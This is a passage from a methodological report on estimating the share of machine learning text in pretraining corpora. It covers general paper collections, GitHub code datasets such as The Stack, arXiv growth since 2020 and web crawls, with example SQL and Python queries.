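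Collections that cover all of science often label papers with a broad field of study, such as medicine or computer science. A count by field gives the share of computer science, and the analyst then has to estimate how much of it is about machine learning. Stanford HAI's figures from earlier provide a rough conversion: 40.9% of computer science papers from 2024 were about AI, and 76% of those had the machine learning label. If computer science made up 10% of a collection's tokens, the calculation would be:

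10% × 40.9% × 76% = 3.1%

The 10% is illustrative. The result is probably too high for a collection with many older papers, because AI used to make up less of computer science. It leaves out studies from other fields that use machine learning, but it falls within the range of CSET's counts of AI papers.

At a machine learning share of 3.1%, a general collection of 50 billion tokens would contain about 1.6 billion tokens of machine learning text, less than a quarter of the central estimate for arXiv. It would need more than 200 billion tokens to contain as much machine learning text as arXiv. Adding a general collection to a corpus therefore adds some machine learning text but lowers the machine learning share of the scientific papers.

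Some of that text will also be in the arXiv portion. The same paper can be in one dataset as typesetting source and in another as text extracted from a PDF. These versions may differ too much for an exact-match search to pair them. Matching papers by title or by DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign, works better. As with copied web pages, the analyst should count every version that stays in the training data.

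The gap between document share and token share can be especially wide in collections that mix full papers with abstracts. Suppose a collection has 10,000 full computer science papers of 8,000 tokens each and 90,000 medical abstracts of 250 tokens each. Computer science would make up 10% of the documents but 78% of the tokens. Anyone who uses a published field-of-study count therefore needs to know how many of the entries are full papers.

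## Counting machine learning code in GitHub datasets

Unlike arXiv, GitHub doesn't require a subject category, and its topic tags are optional. In *DRAGON*, Balla, Zacchiroli and colleagues (2026) put the proportion of repositories with any tags at roughly 4%. The big public code datasets have no subject field either, so an estimate has to start from the files.

### How the datasets are built

The Stack v2 is the best documented of these datasets. BigCode, an open collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built it from Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public source code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. BigCode took the September 2023 version of the archive and extracted the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch. It kept files with a permissive licence or none, and left out those with commercial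 or copyleft licences (copyleft requires derived works to carry the same terms). It used software to identify each file's programming language, and removed near-duplicates, automatically generated files and files that were mostly data.

The first version of The Stack had only permissively licensed code, but the second also includes code with no licence. Researchers often publish code without a licence, so this change probably brought in more research-level ML content.

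Stack-Edu (2025) is a subset of The Stack v2 that a classifier selected for educational value. The Stack v3 (2026) is a new crawl of GitHub that ended in August 2025. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the full corpus has more than 110 TB of code from 224 million repositories. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news summary, puts the filtered training set at about 4.9 trillion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the previous version.

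The published breakdowns cover language, licence and size. The metadata for The Stack v3 also marks near-duplicates, generated files and vendored files, which are copies of other people's libraries. Language is the most useful of these, because most machine learning code is in Python. The next table uses the sizes that Lozhkov and colleagues give for 32 popular languages, and its shares are calculated from those sizes.

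| Dataset | Python | All 32 languages | Python share by size | Python share by files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Stack v1, deduplicated | 64 GB | 876 GB | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| The Stack v2, deduplicated | 233 GB | 6,457 GB | 3.6% | 7.3% |
| The Stack v2, training set | 192 GB | 1,923 GB | 10.0% | 10.6% |

Between the second row and the third, Python lost less than a fifth of its text, but its share of the dataset nearly tripled because most of the HTML was removed. HTML fell from 2,420 GB to 99 GB, which accounts for about half of the total reduction. If, for illustration, 8% of Python text were about machine learning, that text would make up 0.3% of the dataset before filtering and 0.8% after. The filters don't select by subject, but they still change this estimate, so a published language share is only useful for the exact version of the dataset it describes.

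### Subject labels from a language model

In *CodeGraph*, Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting files by subject. They ran a 30-billion-parameter coding model over 144.9 million Stack-Edu files in 14 programming languages. The model generated free-text labels for each file's application domain and any algorithms and design patterns it found. The researchers then merged variant spellings and linked the labels to Wikidata, a public database of concepts.

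Web development was the most common domain, with 62.1 million files, followed by databases (27.1 million), data science (24.9 million) and games (16.4 million). The text does not include a figure for machine learning, but every domain ranked fifth or lower has at most 8.2 million files, so at most 5.7% of the files can be labeled machine learning (derived). Python makes up 16.9% of the files, so even if all 8.2 million were in Python, they would be only about a third of the Python files.

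This is an upper bound for one label, and some relevant files surely have other labels. A script that trains a scikit-learn model may be labeled data science, and separate labels for deep learning or computer vision would split the subject further. The counts for the twelve most common domains also add up to more than 180 million, well above the number of files in the dataset, so files can have several labels. A file from a shopping site with a recommendation feature could appear under both machine learning and web development.

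The labels are fairly noisy. Seventeen people from university courses on algorithms and AI judged labels on 127 files. They found 68% acceptable and 18% wrong, and were unsure about the rest, but their agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.21 for domains. A second model accepted about 88% of the labels on 10,000 files. Pennino and colleagues treat 68% and 88% as the lower and upper limits on precision. Both figures combine all the kinds of label, and neither test measures how many machine learning files the first model missed.

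The labels for the whole dataset are public, so anyone could download them and compute the missing count. Labelling a fresh sample would also take little compute. The project used about 400,000 GPU-hours, or 10 GPU-seconds per file, so 20,000 files would take about 55 GPU-hours.

### Tags and searches

Tags look like a cheap substitute, but scaling up from the tagged 4% assumes that machine learning developers tag their work as often as everyone else. Suppose that 2% of repositories are about machine learning, and that 10% of those have tags, compared with 4% of the others. Machine learning would then make up about 5% of the tagged repositories, two and a half times its true share. (All of these rates are invented.)

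A classifier can supply tags for the repositories that lack them. Balla and colleagues trained one on 825,000 tagged repositories to choose from 239 topics. It uses the names of files and folders, plus the project's introductory page, the README, if there is one. The names are useful because 42% of the repositories in Software Heritage have no README, and names like `train.py` and `checkpoints` suggest machine learning. The classifier's F1 score over its top five predictions was 60.8%. That is good enough for browsing, but estimating a rare subject's share would require the correction for false positives described earlier.

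Researchers who study machine learning software usually find it through GitHub's search. *Studying the Characteristics of AIOps Projects on GitHub* (2022) searched for two general phrases, and *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (2023) searched for lines of code that load a library. *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024) searched Python projects for the names of three libraries, and *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) searched by a topic tag.

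| Study | Search | Repositories found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Studying the Characteristics of AIOps Projects on GitHub* | "machine learning" or "deep learning", with at least one star and one fork | 87,276 |
| *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* | Import statements for seven libraries | 1,547 |
| *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* | PyTorch; TensorFlow; Keras | 64,000; 50,500; 24,800 |
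| *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* | The tag `machine-learning`, with more than 1,000 stars | 916 |

(A star is a user's bookmark, and a fork is a user's own copy of a repository.)

These numbers depend far more on the search method than on how much machine learning code exists. Even if no repository was counted twice, the three library counts in the third row would total 139,300, or 0.03% of the 420 million repositories that GitHub reports. GitHub's repository search mainly looks at names, descriptions and tags, so it misses projects that use PyTorch but don't mention it in those fields.

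Searches inside the code have a different limit, because GitHub shows only the first 1,000 results of a query. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) describes this limit and avoids it by splitting its import searches into narrower ones with fewer than 1,000 results each. The figure of 1,547 in the table may partly reflect the same limit.

Searches also return projects that only mention a library. *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (2026) cites a repository that mentions vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently, in its documentation but never uses it in its code. The study also excluded repositories with fewer than 50 stars and any with "tutorial", "demo" or "example" in the name. These filters make sense for studying serious projects, but a pretraining corpus includes tutorials and student homework.

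### Imports and dependency files

A Python file normally has to import a library before using it, with a line such as `import torch` for PyTorch. An analyst with the files can search for these lines. This works even if a repository has no README, and it ignores libraries mentioned only in the documentation.

The main weakness is that the list of libraries goes out of date. *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2022) counted function calls and found almost twice as many to TensorFlow as to PyTorch. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) found PyTorch in 78% of its 2,928 systems, scikit-learn in 52% and TensorFlow in 38%. The two studies measured different things, but a list built around TensorFlow would now miss a lot of machine learning code. The logging study's seven libraries included Theano and Caffe,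 which few people still use, but not JAX, Google's library for numerical computing and neural networks.

More than half of the 2,928 systems use several libraries, so the percentages add up to 168%. Adding the separate counts would give about 4,900 systems. As with arXiv's cross-lists, the analyst should check each file against the whole list of libraries and count it once.

Searching for imports of machine learning libraries misses files that belong to a machine learning project but import only the project's own modules. A file that starts with `from .layers import Attention` may define an entire language model without naming PyTorch. The search also misses neural networks written from scratch. It can also count code that isn't machine learning, since some physicists use PyTorch just for fast arithmetic on graphics chips.

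A dependency file, such as `requirements.txt`, lists the libraries that a project needs. Researchers can use it to classify a whole repository as machine learning code, including the files that don't import a machine learning library. But many loose scripts and notebooks don't have one, and a project may list a library that it no longer uses. Lozhkov and colleagues removed most plain text files from their training set but kept those with "requirement" in the name, so this method works on the filtered data too.

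None of these repository studies can supply the number that an estimate needs most, the fraction of all Python text in files that import a machine learning library. They begin with repositories that already look relevant, so they have no denominator. The Stack v3 has one. Its full corpus stores Python files separately, with the content and size of each. After loading a random sample of them into a table called `python_files`, an analyst could run this query in DuckDB, a free database program:

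```sql
SELECT
  1.0 * SUM(size_bytes) FILTER (WHERE ml) / SUM(size_bytes) AS imports_ml,
  1.0 * SUM(size_bytes) FILTER (WHERE ml AND trains) / SUM(size_bytes) AS trains_model
FROM (
  SELECT size_bytes,
    regexp_matches(content,
      '(?m)^\s*(import|from)\s+(torch|tensorflow|keras|jax|flax|sklearn)\b') AS ml,
    regexp_matches(content,
      '\.backward\(|nn\.Module|GradientTape|value_and_grad|\.fit\(') AS trains
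  FROM python_files
) AS labelled;
```

The first result is the fraction of Python text in files that import one of the six listed packages. `sklearn` is the import name of scikit-learn, and `flax` is a neural network library for JAX. The search misses a few forms, such as `import os, torch`, but those should be uncommon. The second result counts only files that also appear to define or train a model.

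### Code that trains models and code that calls them

The second result matters because an import doesn't show what the code does with the library. A file that imports PyTorch may contain a new optimiser, which is research-level ML content, or it may load a trained model and use it to check whether a photo shows a cat, which is applied ML content.

Studies of machine learning software differ in which projects they include. *MLmisFinder* (2026) collected 817 repositories that appeared to use cloud services such as Azure's AI tools, where another company has usually trained the model and the developer's code only sends it requests. *Green Architectural Tactics in ML-enabled Systems* (2026) was meant to cover only projects that produce models, and its two filters cut 3,854 machine learning projects to 205, or 5%. The share of projects that train models could be higher than 5%, because only one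 of the filters was about training.

Some text patterns help to separate the two kinds of code. In PyTorch, `.backward()` computes how to adjust a model's parameters, and a class that builds on `nn.Module` usually defines part of a network. A call to `generate` or to OpenAI's API usually means that the model is already trained. scikit-learn's `.fit()` is harder to classify because it trains a model, but a student who fits a standard classifier to a table of house prices is doing applied work. The query above includes `.fit()`, so its second result is an upper bound on research-level Python code among the files it finds.

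Code that involves the same library can also be either research-level or applied. vLLM's source code is research-level because it is about making models run faster, while a ten-line script that starts vLLM for a customer service chatbot is applied. A person or a language model should therefore read a few hundred of the matching files before anyone reports a research-level share.

### Files or repositories

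Whether the unit is the file or the repository can change the answer more than any of the choices above. Take an invented collection of three repositories:

| Repository | Python files | Files that import an ML library | Files really about machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code for training a language model | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Company website with a spam detector | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Online shop | 900 | 0 | 0 |

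Of the 2,000 files, 75 (3.8%) are machine learning code. Counting only the files that import a machine learning library gives 45 (2.3%). Counting every file in a repository with at least one such import gives 1,100 (55%). A compromise is to count every file in a repository if at least a tenth of its files import a machine learning library, and only the importing files otherwise. This gives 105 files (5.3%).

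Real collections have the same problem. The 2,928 systems in the 2024 study average 34,000 lines of code, or roughly 100 million in total. The largest, Microsoft's Azure SDK for Python, has 10 million lines, about a tenth of the total (derived). Most of that repository is for managing storage, databases and other cloud services. In *Green Architectural Tactics in ML-enabled Systems*, projects average 164,248 lines but the median is only 41,205, so a few very large projects would again dominate a count of whole repositories.

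The file, suggested earlier as the natural unit for code, is therefore still the better default for a token share.

### Notebooks

A Jupyter notebook combines code, its output and written notes. Data scientists use them heavily, so notebooks probably contain far more machine learning per token than ordinary Python files. JetBrains (2020) downloaded 9.72 million notebooks from GitHub in October 2020 and found that the vast majority used Python.

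Tables that break a dataset down by programming language can leave out notebooks, because a notebook is stored as structured data rather than as a Python file. BigCode's 2023 *StarCoder Training Dataset* has 13 GB of notebooks and 783 GB of code in total, so the notebooks are about 1.7% of the size of the code. They are a fifth of the size of the deduplicated Python in The Stack v1.

The size of notebooks depends a lot on how they are processed. The full corpus of The Stack v3 keeps notebooks with their outputs, including embedded images, while the training set keeps only the code and notes. A notebook with 10 KB of code and a 300 KB chart would count 31 times as much in the full corpus as in the training set. An analyst should measure notebooks after removing their outputs.

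Notebooks also blur the report's distinction between text that discusses machine learning and code that implements it. In JetBrains' *We Downloaded 10,000,000 Jupyter Notebooks From Github*, which contains the calculations behind the 2020 figures, 71.9% of the notebooks analysed include written notes. The natural solution is to split each notebook into its cells and count the notes as discussion. The analyst can still use an import in the first cell to work out what the later cells are about.

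### Copies and filters

Most files on GitHub are copies. For the first version of The Stack, BigCode downloaded 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were unique, according to a forum repost of *The Stack*. The average unique file appeared about ten times. Some of the unique files were also near-duplicates of each other, and *The Stack* (2022) reports that removing near-duplicates improved the coding models trained on the data.

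Deduplication lowers the machine learning share if people copy machine learning code more than other code, and raises it if they copy it less. Suppose machine learning code makes up 1% of unique files. If each of those files has 30 copies and every other file has 10, the share before deduplication is 2.9%. If each machine learning file has only 5 copies, the share is 0.5%. Both cases are plausible, because people fork popular model repositories thousands of times, but web developers also paste the same few JavaScript libraries into many projects.

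Deduplication probably removes a lot of machine learning code written for course assignments. At least 2.76% of the notebooks in the JetBrains analysis came from online courses, and hundreds of students may hand in almost the same neural network. The Stack v3 groups files that overlap by an estimated 70% or more, and the training set includes only one file from each group, normally the one from the repository with the most stars.

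That rule makes repository-level counts less reliable. If a student's project contains a copied training script, deduplication keeps the script only in the famous repository, and the student's remaining files no longer look like machine learning. It is safer to classify repositories using the full corpus, which keeps all near-duplicates, and then count the tokens that remain in the training set. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports an additional problem with The Stack v2, where a bug made deduplication discard more files than BigCode intended.

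Quality filters can raise or lower the machine learning share. Removing HTML and large data files raises it by shrinking the rest of the dataset. The filters for The Stack v2 also drop files with very long lines and YAML files of more than 512 lines, which could remove some settings files for training runs. Stack-Edu is filtered for educational code, which might favour tutorials on neural networks over messy research code. That would raise the applied share and lower the research-level share.

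### From language share to machine learning share

The calculation is:

machine learning code tokens = (Python tokens × machine learning fraction of Python) + (notebook tokens × machine learning fraction of notebooks) + allowance for C++ and CUDA

An allowance for code in languages other than Python is necessary because the fastest parts of machine learning software are not written in it. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) notes that PyTorch and TensorFlow are both written in C++ and Python and rely on libraries for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips.

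The example below uses the training set of The Stack v2, which has about 550 billion tokens. It assumes that all languages have the same number of bytes per token. That gives about 55 billion tokens for Python (10.0% of the text) and 60 billion for C++ (11.0%). Notebooks have about 9 billion if their share is the same as in the 2023 dataset. The machine learning fractions are illustrative.

| Part of the dataset | Tokens | Machine learning fraction (low, central, high) | Machine learning tokens (low, central, high) |
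| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 55 billion | 4%, 8%, 15% | 2.2, 4.4, 8.3 billion |
| Notebooks | 9 billion | 30%, 45%, 60% | 2.7, 4.1, 5.4 billion |
| C++, with an allowance for CUDA | 60 billion | 0.5%, 1%, 3% | 0.3, 0.6, 1.8 billion |
| Whole dataset | 550 billion | 0.9%, 1.6%, 2.8% | 5.2, 9.1, 15.5 billion |

The central estimate is that machine learning makes up 1.6% of the GitHub dataset, a tenth of its 16% share of arXiv. The GitHub dataset is so much larger, though, that it contains more machine learning tokens than arXiv's 7 billion.

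Notebooks make up less than 2% of the dataset but contribute nearly half of the central total. Measuring how many of them import a machine learning library would therefore improve the estimate almost as much as doing the same for Python files. The C++ row matters much less for the total. The 2022 study found that TensorFlow and PyTorch together grew by about 0.9 million lines a year. At ten tokens per line, a decade of that growth would be only 90 million tokens. But the row includes GPU kernels and other code for making models faster, so it is probably much more important for AI research ability than its size suggests.

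The table omits three kinds of file. Programs in JavaScript and other languages that call a finished model are applied content at most. Settings files for training runs are often research-level but short. The largest omission is probably Markdown, the format of most README files. Markdown makes up 12.7% of the text in the 32 languages, more than Python. If 2% of it were about machine learning, it would add 1.4 billion tokens to the text that discusses machine learning, rather than to the code that implements it.

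Applying the same shares to The Stack v3 would give about 80 billion machine learning tokens. This estimate is less certain, because C++ and HTML grew especially fast in the new version and Python's share may have fallen. If Python's share halved and the other two shares stayed the same, the machine learning share would fall to 1.2% and the total to about 60 billion tokens, still more than eight times the central estimate for arXiv. Hugging Face publishes the size of each language in The Stack v3, so replacing this guess with Python's actual share would take a few minutes. Measuring how much of each language is machine learning code would take longer, but the query above would provide a first figure for Python.

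## Measuring growth since 2020

The estimates so far cover different periods. WebOrganizer's pages come from crawls that ended in 2022, The Stack v2 is a copy of GitHub code from September 2023, and the arXiv figures run to the end of 2025. Machine learning grew a lot between those dates, so estimating its share at a single date requires adjusting the older figures. The size of the adjustment depends on which measure of growth is used.

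### Stock and flow

A stock is everything that an archive holds on a given date, and a flow is what it gained in one period. Take an invented archive of 1 million documents, of which 10,000 (1%) are about some topic. It gains 50,000 documents a year:

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New documents on the topic | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Topic's share of new documents | 2% | 4% |
| All documents on the topic at year-end | 11,000 | 13,000 |
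| Size of the archive at year-end | 1,050,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Topic's share of the archive | 1.05% | 1.18% |

The topic's share of new documents doubled, while its share of the archive rose by about an eighth. If the share of new documents then stayed at 4%, the archive would need another nine years to reach 2%. The general rule is:

new stock share = old stock share + (flow share − old stock share) × (new documents ÷ all documents after the addition)

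The last factor is about 4.5% in the second year, so the archive closes only a small part of the gap each year. arXiv closes its gap about twice as fast, because papers from 2025 made up nearly 10% of its total at the end of that year.

Growth figures in headlines usually count the new documents added each year, but a pretraining corpus consists mostly of documents accumulated over earlier years. If the number of new machine learning papers doubles in a year, machine learning's share of the full arXiv archive will change much less.

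### arXiv from 2020 to 2026

arXiv received 181,630 submissions in 2021, and 33.6% of them had computer science as their primary subject. The next table extends this in both directions.

| Year | All submissions | Computer science as primary subject | Share of the year's submissions | Share of the archive at year-end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 178,000 (derived) | 59,288 | 33% | 15% |
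| 2021 | 181,630 | 60,989 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 185,000 (derived) | 70,084 | 38% | 18% |
| 2023 | 208,493 | 88,000 (interpolated) | 42% | 20% |
| 2024 | 244,000 (third party) | 109,000 (interpolated) | 45% | 23% |
| 2025 | 284,486 | 136,823 | 48% | 25% |

The computer science counts for 2020, 2022 and 2025 come from *Article statistics for 2020*, *Article statistics for 2022* and *Article statistics for 2025*. The two interpolated counts assume steady percentage growth between 2022 and 2025. The total for 2023 comes from *Annual Report 2023*. The 33.6% growth figure in that report is the rise in all submissions from 2019 to 2023 and is unrelated to computer science's share in 2021.

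The 2024 total is the least reliable of the annual totals because it comes from Open Data Pages, a third-party statistics site, but it passes a rough check. *Monthly Submissions* lists 2,980,812 submissions up to 12 March 2026. Subtracting the 1,999,183 that arXiv had at the end of 2021, the totals for 2023 to 2025, and about 60,000 for early 2026 leaves about 185,000 for 2022. That is a plausible increase from the 2021 total of 181,630, so the 2024 figure can't be far wrong unless another error offsets it.

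Computer science's share of new papers rose from 33% to 48% in five years. Its share of the whole archive rose from 15% to 25%, which is still below its 33% share of new papers in 2020.

Most of this growth came after 2022. The number of new computer science papers grew by about 9% a year from 2020 to 2022 and by 25% a year from 2022 to 2025. The pandemic probably contributed to the slow start, since researchers may have written up old work in 2020 and then had less new data to publish in 2021. The 2021 count also comes from a different arXiv tally, so the tiny rise from 2020 to 2021 may partly reflect a difference in counting. An analyst who projects from these figures should say which years the growth rate covers, because the average for 2020 to 2025 is only 18%.

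The share of papers from outside computer science that were cross-listed to it barely changed, from 10.2% in 2020 (12,154 papers) to 10.4% in 2025 (15,395 papers; both percentages derived). This is some evidence that machine learning has not been spreading quickly through the rest of arXiv. The evidence is not strong, because many of the cross-listed papers are about numerical analysis or control engineering, and a physicist who uses a neural network may not cross-list the paper.

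Cross-listing habits also change. *Article statistics for 2023* lists 1,501 statistics papers for the first three months of that year, with 1,106 cross-lists from other archives. In the same months of 2026 there were 2,380 papers, an increase of 59%, but cross-lists rose only 13%, to 1,255. One possible reason is that machine learning researchers have become less likely to add stat.ML to a paper already in cs.LG. If so, a series for stat.ML alone would understate the growth of the field.

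None of this isolates machine learning within computer science. It probably grew faster than the rest, since cs.LG, cs.CV and cs.CL all grew in 2021 while many smaller computer science categories shrank. The computer science series is therefore a cautious guide to the growth of machine learning papers. The Python program from the arXiv section can produce the exact series. Instead of testing for 2025, it should read the year of each paper's first version and keep separate totals for each year:

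```python
year = paper["versions"][0]["created"].split()[3]
```

Counts for 2026 are only partial, so this comparison uses January of each year to avoid seasonal swings. Including cross-lists, computer science on arXiv had 4,271 papers in January 2020, 5,503 in January 2022 and 9,602 in January 2025. *Authors and titles for January 2026* has 10,471 entries, 9% more than in January 2025. arXiv as a whole passed 3 million articles in 2026, about six months sooner than its founder, Paul Ginsparg, had predicted in 2022.

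### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers (which argue for a view instead of reporting results) only if a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The rule could make arXiv paper counts from before and after the change less comparable, because it covers surveys of language model research.

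The monthly counts seem to show an effect at first. Computer science papers fell by 17% from October to November 2025. But they also fall in other years, and November 2025 had only 20 weekdays, compared with 23 in October:

| Year | October | November | Fall | Fall per weekday (derived) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 6,353 | 5,348 | 16% | 12% |
| 2022 | 7,339 | 6,530 | 11% | 15% |
| 2025 | 13,732 | 11,386 | 17% | 5% |

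The fall in submissions per weekday after the announcement was the smallest of the three. So there is no sign in the monthly totals that the rule reduced submissions, though a small effect is possible. For example, if reviews and position papers had been 3% of the October total, that would be about 400 papers, too few for their loss to be noticeable among swings of this size.

The effect could be larger on tokens than on papers, since surveys tend to be long. Some of the missing papers are only delayed, because authors can post a review once a journal accepts it. A better test would use arXiv's metadata to count the papers each month with "survey", "review" or "position" in the title. Any chart should also mark January 2026, when arXiv stopped accepting an institutional email address as sufficient endorsement for new authors.

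### GitHub projects that use AI

GitHub publishes much larger growth figures than arXiv, but they measure something else. Its annual report, *Octoverse 2025*, counted about 1.1 million public repositories that import a software kit for working with large language models, about 694,000 of them less than a year old. Taking the older repositories as the previous year's total suggests about 2.7-fold growth in a year (derived), although some of them must have added such a kit during the year.

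Most of these kits only send requests to a model someone else trained, so the typical project in this count is at most applied ML content.

Stanford's AI Index uses a broader count supplied by GitHub. It includes public repositories that have AI-related tags or depend on PyTorch, TensorFlow or OpenAI's Python library. PyTorch and TensorFlow can train models, while OpenAI's library mostly calls models that are already trained, so the count includes both projects that train models and projects that only use them.

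The AI Index's editions are also inconsistent with each other. The 2024 edition reported about 1.8 million AI projects for 2023. The 2025 edition reported about 4.3 million for 2024 and a rise of 40%, which implies about 3.1 million for 2023. Combining the two published counts would give growth of 139% instead of 40%. The whole series should come from a single edition, and any comparison with *Octoverse* has to allow for the different definitions.

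GitHub's Innovation Graph, a set of quarterly statistics by country, counts the developers who contribute to repositories with a given topic tag. It looks more promising because it covers topics over time, but it doesn't measure how much code those developers write, and it misses repositories without tags, which are the great majority.

Total growth can mislead someone who cares about research ability. Suppose that 1,000 projects train models and another 1,000 only call existing ones. In a year, the first group grows by 20% and the second triples. The total rises 110%, from 2,000 to 4,200, but 2,000 of the 2,200 added projects only call models. The number of machine learning tokens could grow more slowly than the number of projects, because a large website may need only one or two files to call a model.

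Comparing successive code datasets doesn't solve the problem. The training set of The Stack grew about ninefold between its second and third versions, although the copies of GitHub behind them were made less than two years apart. New code explains only part of that growth, because the collection method and filters also changed, and the deduplication bug mentioned earlier had shrunk the second version.

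Growth on GitHub could be measured by running the import search from the previous section on two dated copies of the site, such as two versions of the Software Heritage archive. Both copies need the same filters, deduplication and list of libraries. The list should include libraries used at any point in the period, or the decline of TensorFlow will look like a decline in machine learning. This comparison would measure how the machine learning share of all the code collected changed between the two dates. Sorting repositories by the year they were created takes less work and comes closer to measuring the share of new code each year, but it leaves out deleted projects and misdates a 2019 repository that started using PyTorch in 2025.

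### Building a series for the web

Web pages don't come with subject labels, so the web has no counterpart to arXiv's yearly totals. Some substitutes are easy to get, but they are poor measures of growth:

- **Stack Exchange tags:** These question-and-answer sites let anyone count questions tagged `pytorch` or `machine-learning` by month. But programmers now put many of their questions to chatbots, and Stack Overflow, the largest of the sites, gets far fewer questions than it did in 2022. A falling count therefore doesn't mean falling interest. The share of questions with a tag is better, as long as people with machine learning questions haven't left at a different rate.
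- **Page counts for specialist sites:** Common Crawl's public index shows how many pages each crawl took from a site that hosts models or tutorials. Because of how the crawler scores domains, a rise may only mean that more sites link to that one.
- **Phrase frequencies:** Few web pages used "large language model" in 2020. Its growth since then partly reflects a new name for an old subject, and much of the rest is probably general AI talk.

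A better approach is to run one classifier over samples from dated crawls. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) did this to measure machine-written text rather than machine learning content. Pew ran a detector called Open Pangram on almost half a million English pages from Common Crawl, in samples that started in January 2021. The detector flagged 10% of a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, and more than a third of the pages in that month's sample that were published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

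Those figures again differ because one measures the accumulated stock of pages and the other measures the flow of new ones. If nearly all the flagged pages are recent, then recent pages make up less than about 30% of the sample (derived). The rest are older pages, which new writing does not change.

This matters for machine learning too. Suppose that machine learning makes up 0.5% of the older pages and 1.5% of the recent ones, with recent pages at 30% of the total. The share in the whole crawl would be 0.8%. A threefold jump in new writing would have raised the overall share by only 60%. (The two machine learning shares are invented.)

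To adapt Pew's design to machine learning, an analyst would:

1. Pick one crawl a year, ideally from the same month, starting in 2020.
2. Extract the text from the raw pages again with one program, and apply one set of filters to every year.
3. Draw random passages and run the same version of the classifier on all of them.
4. Label a fresh sample from each year by hand or with a strong model, and correct that year's result for the classifier's mistakes.
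5. Report the three classes separately, both for all pages and for recent pages alone.

Pew's sample of 10,000 pages is large enough to measure something that affects a tenth of the web. If a class makes up 0.5% of pages, the sample would contain about 50 examples, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.36% to 0.64%. With simple random sampling, distinguishing 0.5% in one year from 0.6% in another would require around 42,000 labelled passages from each year. The stratified method from the earlier section would reduce that number considerably.

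Using the same classifier for every year prevents changes in the classifier from being mistaken for growth, but its recall can still fall as the subject changes. A classifier trained on pages from 2020 will recognize pages about support vector machines, a popular older method, but may miss a page about fine-tuning a chatbot. If the true share doubles from 0.4% to 0.8% while recall falls from 90% to 70%, the classifier will find 0.36% and then 0.56% (ignoring false positives), so the share will appear to grow by only 56%. The training examples should therefore come from every year in the series, and the yearly labels in step 4 must be used to measure recall as well as false positives.

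Essential-Web allows a quicker first estimate, because it already has subject codes for pages from 101 crawls. Running the earlier query separately for each crawl would give a rough series for code 006.3. Before interpreting the series, the analyst should check how Essential-Web handled copies of a page that appears in several crawls. If it kept only the earliest copy, the later crawls would contain mostly new pages, and the series would be closer to a flow.

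### What can distort a web trend

General AI talk is the most obvious problem. Suppose research-level content stays at 0.2% of the web while general AI talk grows from 1% to 4%. A classifier that wrongly labels 5% of the general talk as research-level would report a rise from 0.25% to 0.40%, which is 60% growth in a share that didn't change. Labelling only the first year's pages would not reveal the mistake, since the error was small then.

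Whether to count machine-written pages depends on the question. A developer who trains on them should count them like any others. Someone who wants to know whether people are writing more about machine learning should leave them out, or at least report the share with and without them. They may have only a modest effect on the overall share. If 0.5% of human-written pages and 1% of machine-written pages are about machine learning, an increase in machine-written pages from 1% to 10% of the web would raise the overall share from 0.505% to 0.55%.

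The detector makes mistakes too. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in 1.09% of .com pages from January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT. Most of those pages were probably false positives, although some programs could already write text then. By January 2026, the figure was 9.35% for .com, 4.59% for .org and about 1% for .edu and .gov. Filtering out flagged pages would therefore remove a far larger share of commercial pages than university pages, and would shift a list of machine learning pages towards lecture notes and papers.

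Sites that block crawlers change the sample in a different way. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 web domains that supply popular training datasets, checking their terms of service and robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may copy. It found that restrictions added in a single year covered about 5% of all tokens in C4, a dataset made from a 2019 crawl, and 28% of tokens from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. Some restrictions block one company's crawler but not Common Crawl's, so the loss to Common Crawl is probably smaller.

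The effect of a 5% loss of text on the machine learning share depends on which sites block crawlers. If the lost text contained no machine learning, a share of 0.5% would rise to 0.53%. If 5% of the lost text was about machine learning, the share would fall to 0.26%. News sites' AI content is mostly general discussion, so if they block more than other sites, a crawl could show that discussion levelling off while newspapers publish more of it than ever. If a large host of programming tutorials blocked crawlers, the crawl would lose a lot of applied content.

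Blocking also doesn't remove the pages that Common Crawl has already copied. A developer who combines old and new crawls may still have a site's text from before it blocked the crawler, but none from after. To measure the effect, an analyst could list the domains that appear in every year's crawl and calculate the trend for those alone. A large gap between that trend and the one for all domains would suggest blocking or a change in which sites the crawler visits.

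Pew's own samples show signs of such a change. Among pages from the four domain types that Pew lists, .edu pages made up 5.4% in January 2021 and 3.2% in January 2026 (derived). It isn't clear whether universities blocked the crawler, the crawler took fewer of their pages, commercial sites grew faster, or Pew's selection of pages played a part. University sites hold a lot of lecture notes and papers, so the shift could hide real growth in machine learning text. If machine learning made up 3% of .edu pages and 0.4% of the rest in both years, its overall share would fall from 0.54% to 0.48% just because .edu pages became a smaller part of the total.

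The standard remedy is to calculate the share for each type of site separately, then combine the results using the same weights every year. This measures the trend in what sites publish, unaffected by changes in the mix of site types. A developer who trains on the unmodified crawl also needs the unweighted figure, because if the crawl has fewer university pages, the model is trained on less of their content.

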